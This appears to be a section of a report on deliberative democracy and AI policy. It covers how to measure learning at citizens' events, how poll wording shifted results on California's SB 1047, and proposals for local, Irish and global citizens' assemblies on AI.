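People can change their minds, or come to like their opponents more, without becoming better informed. A legislator who hears that most members of a group support a rule on AI also needs to know how well those members understood it. Being informed can mean knowing the relevant facts, knowing the best arguments on each side, or holding views on policy that fit one's own values and beliefs. A person can meet one of these standards without meeting the others, for example by knowing what an AI law says but not why some people oppose it.

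### Measuring facts, arguments and values

Researchers test factual knowledge with a quiz, but because people guess, a rise in scores can understate the rise in knowledge. On a question with four possible answers, if 40% of participants know the answer and the rest guess, about 40 + 60/4 = 55% will get it right. If 60% know it afterwards, about 60 + 40/4 = 70% will get it right. The score rises by 15 points, while the share of participants who know the answer rises by 20.

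Quiz questions often come from the briefing, so a high score shows that people absorbed the briefing, along with any slant in it. A quiz also needs questions with agreed answers, which rules out much of what people most want to know about AI, such as whether companies will be able to control far more capable systems.

Asking people how much they have learned is easier, but their answers are unreliable. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), people who saw a display of other participants' views reported that they had learned about the subject and shifted their position slightly, but their ratings before and after showed no change in support for the policy. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a workshop on AI regulation that vTaiwan, a Taiwanese consultation project, held in December 2024. Participants rated the exchange of knowledge positively, but such ratings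 measure satisfaction more than learning.

When researchers count the arguments that people can give for and against a proposal, a simple measure of imbalance is:

imbalance = (arguments for − arguments against) / (arguments for + arguments against)

The score is the number of arguments someone gives for a policy minus the number they give against it, divided by the total. It runs from −1, when they can only give arguments against, to 1, when they can only give arguments for. For example, a supporter of compulsory testing for AI who lists four arguments for it and one against before an event scores (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. If she lists five for and three against afterwards, she scores (5 − 3)/8 = 0.25. Her score falls because she knows more of the other side's case, even though she still supports compulsory testing.

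Someone who knows one argument on each side scores zero, as does someone who knows six on each side, so researchers should also report the total number of arguments each person knows. If half the group scores 0.6 and the other half −0.6, the average is zero even though everyone knows more arguments for one side than the other, so researchers should drop the minus signs before averaging. The count also gives a weak objection the same weight as a devastating one, and perfect balance isn't always desirable, because one side may have more good arguments.

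To check whether people's views on policy fit their values, researchers need to ask about both. Suppose that 50 people care most about fair decisions and another 50 about cheap, quick services. Before an event, 28 of the first group and 27 of the second support compulsory testing. Afterwards, 40 of the first group and 18 of the second do. Total support has barely changed, from 55 to 58, but views on testing now depend heavily on what people value, as the gap between the groups has grown from 2 percentage points to 44.

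Before researchers can call a closer fit between people's values and their policy views an improvement, they have to decide which policy fits which value, and that depends on beliefs about what each policy would do. Someone who cares about fairness may reasonably oppose testing AI systems for bias if they think the tests would miss most of it. A person's policy views can also fit their values perfectly because of a false belief. Where values follow party lines, a closer fit pushes the parties apart, so an organiser who judges an event only by whether opinions converged would count this kind of learning as a failure.

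### Learning at events on AI

*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports on the Norwegian deliberative poll whose control group discussed a different subject. Participants considered whether the government should use AI to settle refugees, to choose which people on sick leave to invite to a return-to-work meeting, and to decide on parole. The study's supplement gives the average self-rated knowledge of 118 participants and 89 controls, on a scale from 1 (very good) to 5 (none at all).

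| Self-rated knowledge (lower is better) | Participants: before | After | Controls: before | After | Estimated improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | 3.61 | 3.22 | 3.85 | 3.84 | 0.38 |
| How the authorities settle refugees | 3.93 | 3.44 | 4.09 | 4.12 | 0.52 |
| How officials choose people on sick leave for a meeting | 3.89 | 3.52 | 3.97 | 4.08 | 0.48 |

Participants' ratings of their own knowledge rose from between "little" and "somewhat good" to nearer "somewhat good", while the controls' ratings hardly changed. Participants' support for AI in the three uses also rose, by 0.8 to 1.0 points more than the controls' on a seven-point scale. Arnesen and colleagues link the two results, but the poll can't show that learning caused the rise in support. Participants read the material, talked and heard the experts at the same event, and these activities could have raised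 knowledge and support separately. Nobody tested what participants knew, and spending a day on a subject is likely to make people feel more knowledgeable however much they remember.

In Meta's 2023 forum, the statement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data was similar to a factual quiz question, because its answer is well established. Agreement rose sharply in Spain and the United States, but Chang and colleagues report rises of only 3.9 points in Germany and 2.9 in Brazil.

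Other statements are harder to score. In Brazil, agreement fell most for the statement that chatbots increase the spread of fake news, which was also the statement Spanish participants accepted least by the end. Participants may have learned that the danger was smaller than they had thought, or the event may have made them too optimistic. The survey alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

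### What discussion adds to reading

If people can learn the facts from a booklet, organisers could save a lot of money by posting it to them. The philosopher Robert Goodin has argued that the valuable part of deliberation happens in each person's head, and that conversation is only one way to start it. Hugo Mercier and Hélène Landemore reply that people reason better when somebody challenges them, because they have to respond or revise their view.

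Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, compared the two in a field experiment on immigration reform from August to October 2017. Two US senators, Mike Crapo of Idaho and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, agreed to receive a report on what their constituents concluded. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups and analysed the answers of 402:

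- **Public deliberation (198 people):** They joined a moderated online text chat in groups of two to nine, which lasted 45 minutes to an hour. They saw background information and short videos, discussed the pros and cons of each approach, and said whether they could accept the drawbacks of the policies they favoured.
- **Individual deliberation (102 people):** They worked through the same material and the same trade-offs alone, in a questionnaire that made them spend a minimum time on some screens.
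- **Control (102 people):** They had access to the same information, but could skip it.

Everyone then answered 41 questions. The table shows how far the first two groups scored above the control group, in percentage points.

| | Individual deliberation | Public deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| All 41 questions | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Satisfaction with the session | 4 | 10 |
| Sense of having learned or changed one's mind | 5 | 9 |
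| Enthusiasm about the issue | 3 | 9 |
| Correct answers in the quiz | 7 | 4 |

Public deliberation had the larger overall effect, but mainly on how people felt about the session, the issue and their own progress. People who had worked alone did slightly better on the quiz, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Those who talked were more likely to feel that they had learned something but did not answer more questions correctly, which is another reason to distrust self-rated learning.

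The quiz was a weak measure of knowledge. It had six questions, so gains of 4 and 7 points equal about a quarter and two-fifths of one question. Its reliability score was 0.4, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 for the other scales, which means that a correct answer to one question was a poor predictor of a correct answer to another. Reliability was low partly because the researchers deliberately mixed easy and hard questions. Their statistical model also pulls each result towards its group's average, so the raw gap in favour of working alone was probably wider.

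Public deliberation also took much longer than the other two groups' tasks, which needed only 10 to 20 minutes. Minozzi and colleagues think the benefits may well justify the expense, but acknowledge that they may not. They found no sign that people without degrees gained less from talking, but this was not a strong test because 81% of the sample had a degree.

Their result fits earlier research they cite. Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) found that most of the opinion change in a citizens' jury came before the jurors began to deliberate. Esterling, Neblo and Lazer (2011) found that people who joined online town halls gained most of their knowledge while preparing. A newer experiment suggests that people can prepare without a booklet. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), people who used a chatbot to research issues that concerned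 British voters learned as much as those who used a search engine.

Discussion may still do more to help people give arguments and form views that fit their values, neither of which the senators experiment tested. In the German experiment on political rights for foreigners, those who deliberated could draw on a wider range of arguments. In the Geneva experiment, by contrast, the groups that changed their minds most showed no significant gain in knowledge.

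Another person can also reveal a gap in someone's reasoning that they would never notice while reading alone. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an AI system asked one participant how a work requirement for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, would operate in practice. The participant realised that their support for it rested on "abstract arguments". A good facilitator or a sceptical neighbour could ask the same question. The researchers recorded opinions at the start, after solitary reflection and after group discussion, so they could separate the change at each stage. Events on AI could do the same by adding one questionnaire between the reading and the first conversation. If it included a quiz and a list of arguments, organisers could also see what people learned at each stage.

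### Consultation surveys

The 2025 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation was a consultation survey, in which respondents get a briefing and paired arguments but no discussion. Besides the rule on testing, it covered five proposals, with 13 arguments for regulation and 13 against in all. Experts from each side had reviewed the arguments. As with the testing rule, majorities found every argument on both sides convincing, with 74% to 84% saying so for each supporting argument and 53% to 69% for each opposing one.

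The programme had run a similar survey of 3,610 registered voters in February 2024. Kull, Lewitus and Thomas summarise it in *Large bipartisan majorities favor government regulation of AI*. In 2026 the programme asked shorter questions on the subject, nationally and in politically competitive areas. Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in Colorado’s Battleground District?* (2026) gives the results for 500 adults in one congressional district. The programme chose the 2026 questions because earlier surveys with briefings had found agreement on them, which implies that the 2026 respondents answered without a briefing.

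| Share in favour | February 2024: voters nationwide, with briefing | July–August 2025: adults nationwide, with briefing | May–June 2026: Colorado's 8th district, apparently without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test new AI programs that make high-stakes decisions | 81% | 79% | 79% |
| Let the government audit those already in use | 77% | 78% | 69% |
| Make companies disclose how they trained them | 72% | 74% | – |
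| Label deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made fakes | 83% | 80% | 88% |
| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 88% |
| Create a federal AI agency | 74% | – | 80% |
| Regulate large-scale AI internationally | 77% | – | 78% |
| Seek a treaty against autonomous weapons | 81% | 74% | 78% |

Support is high and fairly steady, but the table can't show what effect the briefing had. The 2026 figures come from one district, with a margin of error of 6 points, and some of the wording changed. The release also gives the same figures for both deepfake proposals, overall and for each party, so one set may be a copying error. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), an ordinary national poll from that August, found that 68% wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure public safety, but it is no better as a comparison because its question was broader than any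 in the table. The programme could measure the effect of its briefings by giving them to a random half of its next sample.

The programme reports that in its 2026 surveys, majorities of both parties agreed on 106 policies nationally, across 14 subjects. Because it picked policies on which the parties had agreed before, this number shows that agreement lasts but is a poor measure of how common it is.

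The 2025 answers give some evidence against the idea that people want to regulate AI only because they know little about it. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 93% favoured compulsory testing, compared with 75% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Independents, 46% of whom had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI, were less favourable than Democrats or Republicans. But education and attention to the news are only rough indicators of knowledge, and the survey had no quiz. It excluded people who rushed through its first quarter, but someone who read every page could still have forgotten the arguments by the end.

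### When experts disagree

A debate gives the two sides equal time regardless of the weight of evidence. That is fair when specialists are evenly divided. If 90% of them accept a claim, however, an audience that sees two speakers on each side may wrongly conclude that specialists are evenly divided, a problem known as false balance. The organisers of a mini-public can avoid it by inviting nine experts from the majority and one from the minority, but the minority then gets a tenth of the time, which may be too little to explain an unfamiliar but correct argument.

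Few specialists dispute that an AI system can pick up biases from its training data, so giving half the time in a debate to someone who denies this would mislead people. But experts disagree enormously about the danger of losing control of AI, as the speakers at the Munk Debate did. It is also hard to say what share of experts holds each view, because that depends on whether one counts machine-learning researchers, economists, lawyers or company employees as experts.

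The Maryland survey illustrates several problems with equal treatment of opposing views. Respondents read that some experts thought highly capable AI programs could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, and that other experts thought this was exaggerated. They could not tell whether the worried experts were one in 20 or one in two. They also read that the survey would return to long-term concerns, but the only later proposal on an international danger was the treaty on autonomous weapons. The 2024 and 2026 surveys did include questions about international regulation of large-scale AI.

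Giving each side the same number of arguments does not make the two sides equally persuasive. On compulsory testing, 47% of respondents found the supporters' best argument "very convincing". It described a program that wrongly accused thousands of people of unemployment fraud, some of whom lost their homes. The five opposing arguments were mostly general warnings about bureaucracy and lost innovation, and none was "very convincing" to more than 25%. The evidence may favour testing, or the opposing arguments may have done worse because they lacked a concrete case, such as a useful medical program that tests had delayed.

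Even the neutral part of the briefing slightly favoured compulsory testing, describing it as "similar to how the government requires testing new drugs". Supporters used the same comparison in their first argument, and opponents rejected it in theirs. Respondents were therefore given one side's analogy as background information before they saw either side's arguments. But opponents made the final argument on this proposal, which may have helped them.

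Mini-publics depend even more on whoever writes the briefing and picks the experts. Before the 2025 forum on AI agents, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* named the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project as an adviser to the companies involved. It later helped check the briefing for balance. The lab says some of the checkers also sat on the expert panels. The same overlap weakened the panel as a check in Meta's chatbot forum.

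Omissions are especially hard for members of a deliberating group to detect, because they can't ask the experts about an argument they have never heard of. In a debate, an opponent has every reason to point out what a speaker left out. Arnesen, Tai and Serban, in *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, summarise earlier research as showing that deliberative polling can make people more optimistic about AI. This may be because participants learn, but a favourable briefing would have the same effect.

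Organisers could test whether the briefing sways participants by commissioning two versions, one from a team that broadly welcomes AI and one from a team of critics, and having each team correct the other's factual errors. They would then randomly assign each discussion room one of the two briefings. If final opinions were similar across the two groups, the choice of briefing could not explain the result. If they differed widely, a single briefing would have given a false impression of what informed people think.

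### Briefings that go out of date

Even a balanced briefing on AI can soon be wrong. The Norwegian participants met in June and September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and Meta's forum on chatbots took place in October 2023. Both groups' estimates of what AI can do are now years out of date, though their conclusions about who should be accountable for a decision may still hold.

The Maryland questionnaire went out in the summer of 2025, but most of the sources it cites about AI and its effects date from 2021 to 2023. One argument against compulsory testing was that the industry had already voluntarily committed to testing its products. The source was a September 2023 White House announcement, made under a president who had since left office. The questionnaire did not show respondents the date, so they could not ask whether companies had kept the promise.

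The legal background to a poll can change quickly, as it did after the October 2025 poll on Colorado's AI law. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order promising a policy framework for AI. Hayden (2026) explains in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that the framework, which followed in March 2026, outlined a federal standard that would override state rules, and that the administration defended it partly by criticising Colorado's law. The poll also left out the kind of AI that most participants would have used themselves, because, as the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab notes, Colorado's law does not deal with generative AI, which produces text and images.

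The state working group's proposed revision came at about the same time. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* reports that the group backed it unanimously, and that critics blamed the original law for the technology company Palantir's recent decision to move its headquarters from Denver to Miami. Participants in October could not have weighed that claim or asked an expert about it. Their views on the duties of a landlord who uses a screening program are probably still useful, but their views on whether a state should regulate AI on its own would need checking again.

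Formats differ in how well they cope with changing facts. A debater can use that morning's news, although nobody will have checked it. A consultation survey takes about 20 minutes, so pollsters can correct the text and repeat it within weeks. Citizens' assemblies struggle most because they typically last most of a year, so the facts can change between the first expert session and the final vote. Organisers can print the date beside each factual claim and have the experts update members before they vote. They can also ask members which developments would change their minds. A recommendation such as "Require a doctor's approval until independent tests show that the system makes fewer mistakes than doctors do" will stay useful for longer than a verdict on current systems.

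## Who sets the question and who acts on the answer

Even a well-informed group's answer can depend on the wording of the question, and the answer changes nothing unless somebody acts on it. The sponsor of a consultation often controls both the wording and the response to the answer.

### Five poll results on one bill

In 2024 California's legislature considered Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of large AI models adopt safety protocols, conduct audits and certify that they complied. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours stricter regulation, says its role is to "both gauge and shape public opinion". *Poll: Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047* reports a survey of 1,000 California voters that AIPI ran on its own in early August. Critics had objected to earlier polls on the bill, so AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote the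 next one with Dean Ball, an opponent of the bill at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports their survey of 1,018 likely voters in mid-September.

| Question | For the bill | Against | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| August, AIPI alone: support or oppose? | 65% | 25% | 40 |
| August, AIPI alone: whose arguments do you agree with? | 70% | 16% | 54 |
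| September, joint: support or oppose? | 62% | 25% | 37 |
| September, joint: whose arguments do you agree with? | 54% | 28% | 26 |
| September, joint: whom do you side with, given who backs each side? | 48% | 33% | 15 |

Support for the bill itself was almost the same in both polls. It fell from 65% to 62%, well within the margin of error of about 6 points for the difference.

Answers about which side's argument people agreed with changed much more. In August, the opposing argument was that the bill would harm innovation and that its supporters were fear-mongering, so anyone who doubted the bill but thought its supporters were sincere had no good answer to choose. In September, the opposing argument was that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry, that lawmakers should deal with current harms, and that long-term risks were a matter for the national government. The share agreeing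 with the opponents rose from 16% to 28%.

The polls differed in more than wording. Legislators amended the bill between the two polls, and one poll sampled likely voters, a narrower group than voters. But those differences should also have affected support for the bill, which hardly changed. A cleaner test would give each wording to a random half of the same sample.

The September poll allows a comparison without this problem, because the same people answered three questions about the same bill. The supporters' lead shrank from 37 points to 26 and then to 15. A campaigner could truthfully report that 62% of voters backed the bill or that only 48% sided with its supporters. If the bill had needed a majority, the choice of question would have determined whether it passed.

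Democrats sided with the supporters by 61% to 24% when the question gave only the arguments, but by 50% to 32% when it also named people on each side. Republicans' answers hardly changed. The named opponents included Nancy Pelosi and London Breed, both prominent Democrats, and the supporters included Elon Musk, so some Democrats may have followed their party. The opponents' arguments also differed between the two questions, so the names may not explain the whole change.

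Adversarial practice can help by producing question wording that both sides have agreed on. In a debate, each side looks for weaknesses in the other's case after the organisers have fixed the motion. Colson and Ball could challenge each other's wording before anyone answered the questions. Ball had every reason to object to an accusation of fear-mongering, which a sympathetic colleague of Colson's might have let through, and Colson could stop Ball from exaggerating the bill's costs. Opponents of the bill could not then easily blame the 62% on slanted questions.

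Two opposing sides can agree on a question that leaves out other views. Californians who thought the bill was too weak, for example, could only answer that they supported or opposed it. The two sides should also agree in advance on which result is the main one. AIPI's headline used the widest of the three gaps between support and opposition, with 2.5 times as many voters for the bill as against it. The narrowest gap would have given a ratio of about 1.5.

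A joint author might also have improved a more recent poll question. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data-centre construction to allow for safeguards. If Austin's summary follows the wording closely, the pause may have got more support, despite being the more drastic step, partly because the question included an argument for it. The question also combined two proposals, so respondents who wanted to pause only data-centre construction could not say so.

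### Objections to mini-publics

The remit of a citizens' assembly is equivalent to the wording of a poll, and a sponsor can choose one that avoids awkward subjects. In Snohomish County, facilitators steered members away from data centres, partly to concentrate on what the county directly controlled. The members finished voting in early June. Later that month, the council paused data-centre development for at least six months while it worked out permanent policies, according to *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium* (Richmond, 2026). The county evidently had important powers over data centres, and it had missed a chance to ask 29 well-prepared residents about them.

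A narrow remit helps because a group with three weekends can't cover everything and a council can act more easily on a specific answer. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests a way to choose the subject, arguing that assemblies are well suited to judging what a society values and how much risk it should accept, which doesn't usually require diagnosing an urgent technical fault. The acceptable error rate for a county's AI system fits that description. Supporters and critics of AI could write the remit together, as Colson and Ball wrote their poll, and members could spend a fixed share of their time on subjects outside it.

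Company sponsorship raises a similar concern. Meta commissioned forums on the kind of product it makes, and six companies took part in Stanford's forum on AI agents. A company can hold a balanced discussion of whether an agent should ask before it spends money without ever asking who should pay when the agent makes a mistake. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, writes that a few AI laboratories and specialist firms control the software for large online deliberations. They therefore decide which voices to highlight and how to present trade-offs, while many public bodies lack the staff to check their work.

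In the companies' defence, they can change a product faster than any legislature can. The Stanford lab, not the companies, ran the forum on agents, and outside organisations checked the briefing. With six companies involved, it is also harder for one to control the agenda, although all six may prefer to avoid the same questions. A stronger safeguard would be a common fund, paid for by the companies, with an independent body that chooses the subjects and publishes every result.

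A government could also use a mini-public to bypass organised critics and still claim to have consulted the public. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates on temporary, randomly chosen groups when it should study lasting publics and how they influence collective behaviour. A trade union will still exist a year after an assembly and can keep asking officials what they did. The Snohomish assembly members whom KNKX saw exchanging phone numbers on the last day have much less leverage.

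But organised groups don't represent everyone either. One Snohomish facilitator, who used to collect public comments for a nearby city, told KNKX that the usual methods attract too many older, retired homeowners and too few working families. Organisers can let campaigners and unions help write the remit, give evidence as witnesses and reply to the draft, while leaving the vote to members chosen by lot.

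The hardest objection to answer is that a few dozen people have no authority to decide for everybody else. But an assembly should be compared with how decisions on AI are made now, and Austin complains that a handful of executives and officials make them in private without political accountability. Austin wants AI governance to be representative, transparent and accountable. A well-run assembly can be representative and transparent, but voters can't remove its members if the policy fails. That is a good reason to leave the final decision to elected politicians or a referendum, though politicians or voters could then ignore the assembly.

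### Objections to contests

Adversarial contests also have a sponsorship problem when one side can far outspend the other. In 2020, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that let them treat their drivers as contractors. Their opponents spent about a tenth as much, and the measure passed with nearly 59% of the vote. Voters might have passed it anyway, but a side that can't afford to answer its opponent's claims can't provide the scrutiny that justifies an adversarial contest.

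Organised interests also influence which questions reach the ballot, because someone has to draft a measure and often collect signatures. People who want a total ban are more likely to do this than people who would be satisfied with a limit on noise. Still, any group that can gather enough support can use a ballot initiative, whereas an assembly usually needs a sponsor who wants one.

Switzerland's referendum system partly remedies the loss of middle options. When parliament offers an alternative to a citizens' initiative, voters can say yes to both and then answer a third question about which they prefer if both pass.

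In the town where a ban on data centres passed by 60 to 40 as the only measure on the ballot, 40 of every 100 voters most wanted strict conditions, 35 a ban and 25 no new rules. On a Swiss ballot, conditions would also pass if the 35 who most wanted a ban preferred conditions to no new rules. The third question would then decide between the two measures, and conditions would win by 65 to 35 because the 25 who wanted no new rules preferred conditions to a ban. Somebody would first have to draft the conditions, which an assembly could do.

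### What officials and companies did with the answers

Before the Snohomish assembly met, the Everett Herald reported that the county council was expected to say which proposals it would implement, which it wouldn't, and why. In June, council member Jared Mead told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt all the proposals, but that it would be a disappointment to "file them away". The council received the members' final report on 8 July, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. Richmond (2026) covered the council's recognition of their work a few days later in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*.

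Mead and his fellow sponsor, Nate Nehring, were due to speak about the assembly at a New America event on 2 November. The announcement mentioned the 35 approved recommendations but no new county rules. There appears to be no public report that the council has adopted any of them or given reasons for rejecting any. Five months is a short time to draft rules and hold public hearings, so this isn't proof of failure. But a written reply to each recommendation would take much less time than legislation, and would at least tell assembly members the status of their proposals.

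The companies in Stanford's forum on AI agents have been even less specific. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement, Joelle Pineau of Cohere said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities of security, privacy and safeguards. Rob Sherman of Meta called the forum an example of how companies and researchers could work together. Neither named a product that their company had changed or would change. Participants had wanted agents to ask for approval before high-stakes actions, so a company could easily have announced which actions now required approval.

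Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* finds the same weakness in earlier company projects. OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of collecting public views, but Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it never came close to what the company's reach could support. Anthropic went further that year. It worked with the Collective Intelligence Project to gather principles from about 1,000 Americans, then trained a model on them. In some areas, the model's answers were less biased than those of a model trained on the company's own principles. Yet in January 2026, Anthropic published new principles that its staff had written with help from outside experts and the model itself, without a similar public process.

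Anthropic's experiment is the clearest case here of public input changing an AI model. It shows that companies are technically able to use public input if they choose to, but nothing obliges them to do so again.

Weinberg notes that public participation in general is often criticized because official responses are unclear or missing, and suggests software that compares recommendations with later decisions and publishes the results. That would make inaction easier to see, but it would be more useful if the sponsor had promised in advance to answer each recommendation by a certain date, because otherwise the record would only show silence. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, an essay collection on digital participation from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam likewise warn that unless institutions commit themselves, online platforms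 can attract participants without giving them real influence.

Policymakers have no better record of acting on polls. The jointly worded poll found 62% support for SB 1047 in mid-September 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill two weeks later.

### Ireland's proposed assembly

Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that the joint committee on AI in Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas, recommended a citizens' assembly as one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report. The committee repeated the recommendation in its second interim report on 9 June 2026. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice chair, James Geoghegan, whose party is part of the government, urged the government to act, citing an estimate that AI could affect up to 40% of Irish jobs. The government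 does not appear to have publicly committed to holding the assembly.

Ireland is a promising place for a citizens' assembly on AI policy because its assemblies have sometimes led to binding votes. One recommended liberalising abortion law, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. But the government can change an assembly's proposal before putting it to voters. A later assembly, on gender equality, wanted the constitution to oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care. In March 2024 the government put forward a weaker wording, under which the state would "strive to support" care within families, and 74% voted against it. Voters might have rejected the assembly's wording too, but it was not on the ballot.

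The committee's proposed subject would also need narrowing. Geoghegan wants an assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology to consider how the country should deal with their effects on every sector. That is much broader than the remit of the Snohomish assembly, and the government could choose almost any part of the report to act on. A question about who should pay to retrain workers whose jobs AI replaces would be harder to evade.

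### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Some campaigners want randomly chosen citizens to influence international decisions. The political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, made an early case for this with Andrew Sorota in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023). *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of national governments and the laboratories building the most advanced AI systems.

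In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower progress, but neither company can safely slow down alone. The American and Chinese governments face the same difficulty with each other. Landemore and Tang start their argument from this situation, which they compare to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any one of them can catch a hare alone. Everyone would rather share the stag, but a hunter who doubts the others will go after a hare.

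The table uses invented numbers to show what the argument depends on. It gives the value of each outcome to a government that has to decide whether to slow down.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 10 | 0 |
| It races: stag hunt | 4 | 4 |
| It races: prisoner's dilemma | 12 | 4 |

If the government thinks its rival will slow down with probability *q*, slowing down is worth 10*q* on average. In a stag hunt, racing is worth 4, so slowing down is better whenever *q* is above 0.4. Assurance can therefore change the government's decision by raising *q*. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 12*q* + 4(1 − *q*), or 4 + 8*q*, which is always more than 10*q*, so the government would race even if it were certain its rival would slow down.

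Landemore and Tang believe the situation is really a stag hunt because a temporary lead could ruin everybody, including whoever holds it. A government that thinks it can control advanced AI may disagree and see a lead as a decisive military advantage. Assurance that others will cooperate would not be enough to persuade that government. It would first have to change its mind about the danger.

Landemore and Tang argue that governments that want to cooperate can reassure each other only with verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators access similar to that of their own employees, which would help with verification. But evaluators can't reassure a rival government if the companies appoint them and set the risk limits they apply. An independent assembly is meant to serve as the witness that all sides believe.

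Ordinary citizens can't detect a secret training run, so the assembly would still depend on technical inspectors. The assembly could more plausibly decide how much risk is acceptable, while the inspectors checked whether companies stayed within that limit. This would replace the companies' own limits with public ones and suit an assembly's strengths. Washington and Beijing would still have to trust the way organisers chose the members, the experts and the inspectors. That would be difficult, given that a county executive and council couldn't agree on whether staff should address an assembly.

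The uptake record is a more serious problem for this plan than for most others. A local assembly still produces some useful ideas even if the council ignores its advice. But if companies or governments can ignore a global assembly without consequence, its judgement gives a rival no reason to expect them to slow down, and *q* does not change. The plan therefore needs commitments before the assembly meets. For example, companies could agree to pause a training run if inspectors found that it exceeded the assembly's limit, and governments could agree to enforce the pause.

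Landemore's slightly earlier plan for a global consultation was less demanding. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they wanted from the technology and what it should never do. People would then improve the resulting draft through online discussions with each other, and national assemblies and referendums would feed into a final global assembly. She expected a first draft within months. She acknowledged that chatbot users don't represent humanity and that AI models tend to reduce the diversity of moral views when they summarise them.

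This plan relies on the companies that the September assembly is supposed to be independent of. Landemore compares the final document to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which gained influence over decades. Slow influence is a reasonable hope for a statement of principles, but it doesn't help much with a race in which the important decisions may come within a few years. She suggests that countries that refuse to take part be excluded from joint safety research or favourable access to chips. Those penalties could work faster, but they depend on the governments that the assembly is trying to influence.

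The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, has the more modest aim of making community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and in September it held workshops on a toolkit for communities that want to organise their own assemblies. Its interim secretariat, Connected by Data, had already outlined five possible models, which The Living Library lists, including a citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports, an independent global assembly, and a series of dialogues around the world.

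Local assemblies could begin without an international agreement and address a council or hospital that is able to act. International deliberation has a less obvious audience. A UN dialogue can put citizens' views in front of diplomats, but no particular diplomat has to respond. A citizens' review of a summit would be easier to follow up if the host government agreed to answer it publicly at the next summit.

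### Joining a panel to a ballot

In a Citizens' Initiative Review, the members of a mini-public write for a definite audience, voters who are about to decide. Oregon held the first official reviews in 2010. In 2011, its legislature created a permanent commission to oversee them but left the commission to raise money from donors.

Over several days, the campaigns for and against a measure present their cases to a panel of about two dozen randomly chosen voters, answer each other and take questions. The panel also hears from independent experts and checks the campaigns' claims. It then writes a page setting out the facts it considers most reliable and important and the best arguments on each side. The state prints this page in the pamphlet it mails to voters before the election.

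This design addresses several objections to both formats. Organised groups can make their case, but they have to persuade people who have time to check what they say. A poorly funded campaign gets as much time as a well-funded one. The panel doesn't need authority to decide for everyone else, because the whole electorate still votes. The result of that vote takes effect without a council's approval.

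The evidence comes from subjects other than AI. In *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review*, Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues (2018) studied one of the first reviews, in which 21 of the 24 panel members opposed a measure setting longer minimum sentences for some repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers. In an online experiment, voters who read the panel's statement knew more about the measure than those who didn't, and were less likely to support it. Már and Gastil (2020) report in *Tracing the Boundaries of Motivated Reasoning* that such statements made voters' factual beliefs more accurate even when the facts didn't favor their side.

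The 2010 measure still passed with 57% of the vote. Many voters had probably never read the statement, and an experiment that gives people the statement to read can't show how many would have opened the pamphlet themselves. The statement also reported how the panel had voted, so some readers may have followed the majority. Later versions left out that count, which makes it more likely that any change in opinion comes from the facts and arguments.

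A review of a data-centre measure could work like this:

1. About ten weeks before the vote, the county invites several thousand voters and draws 22 of those who accept. Its quotas include their current opinion of data centres.
2. The developer's side and the residents' campaign exchange their main claims in writing, so that each can prepare a reply.
3. Over four days, the panel questions both sides, an engineer from the electricity company, a water specialist and a planner from a town that already has a data centre.
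4. The panel writes one page, and each campaign can point out factual errors before the final version.
5. The county posts the page to every registered voter before postal voting begins.

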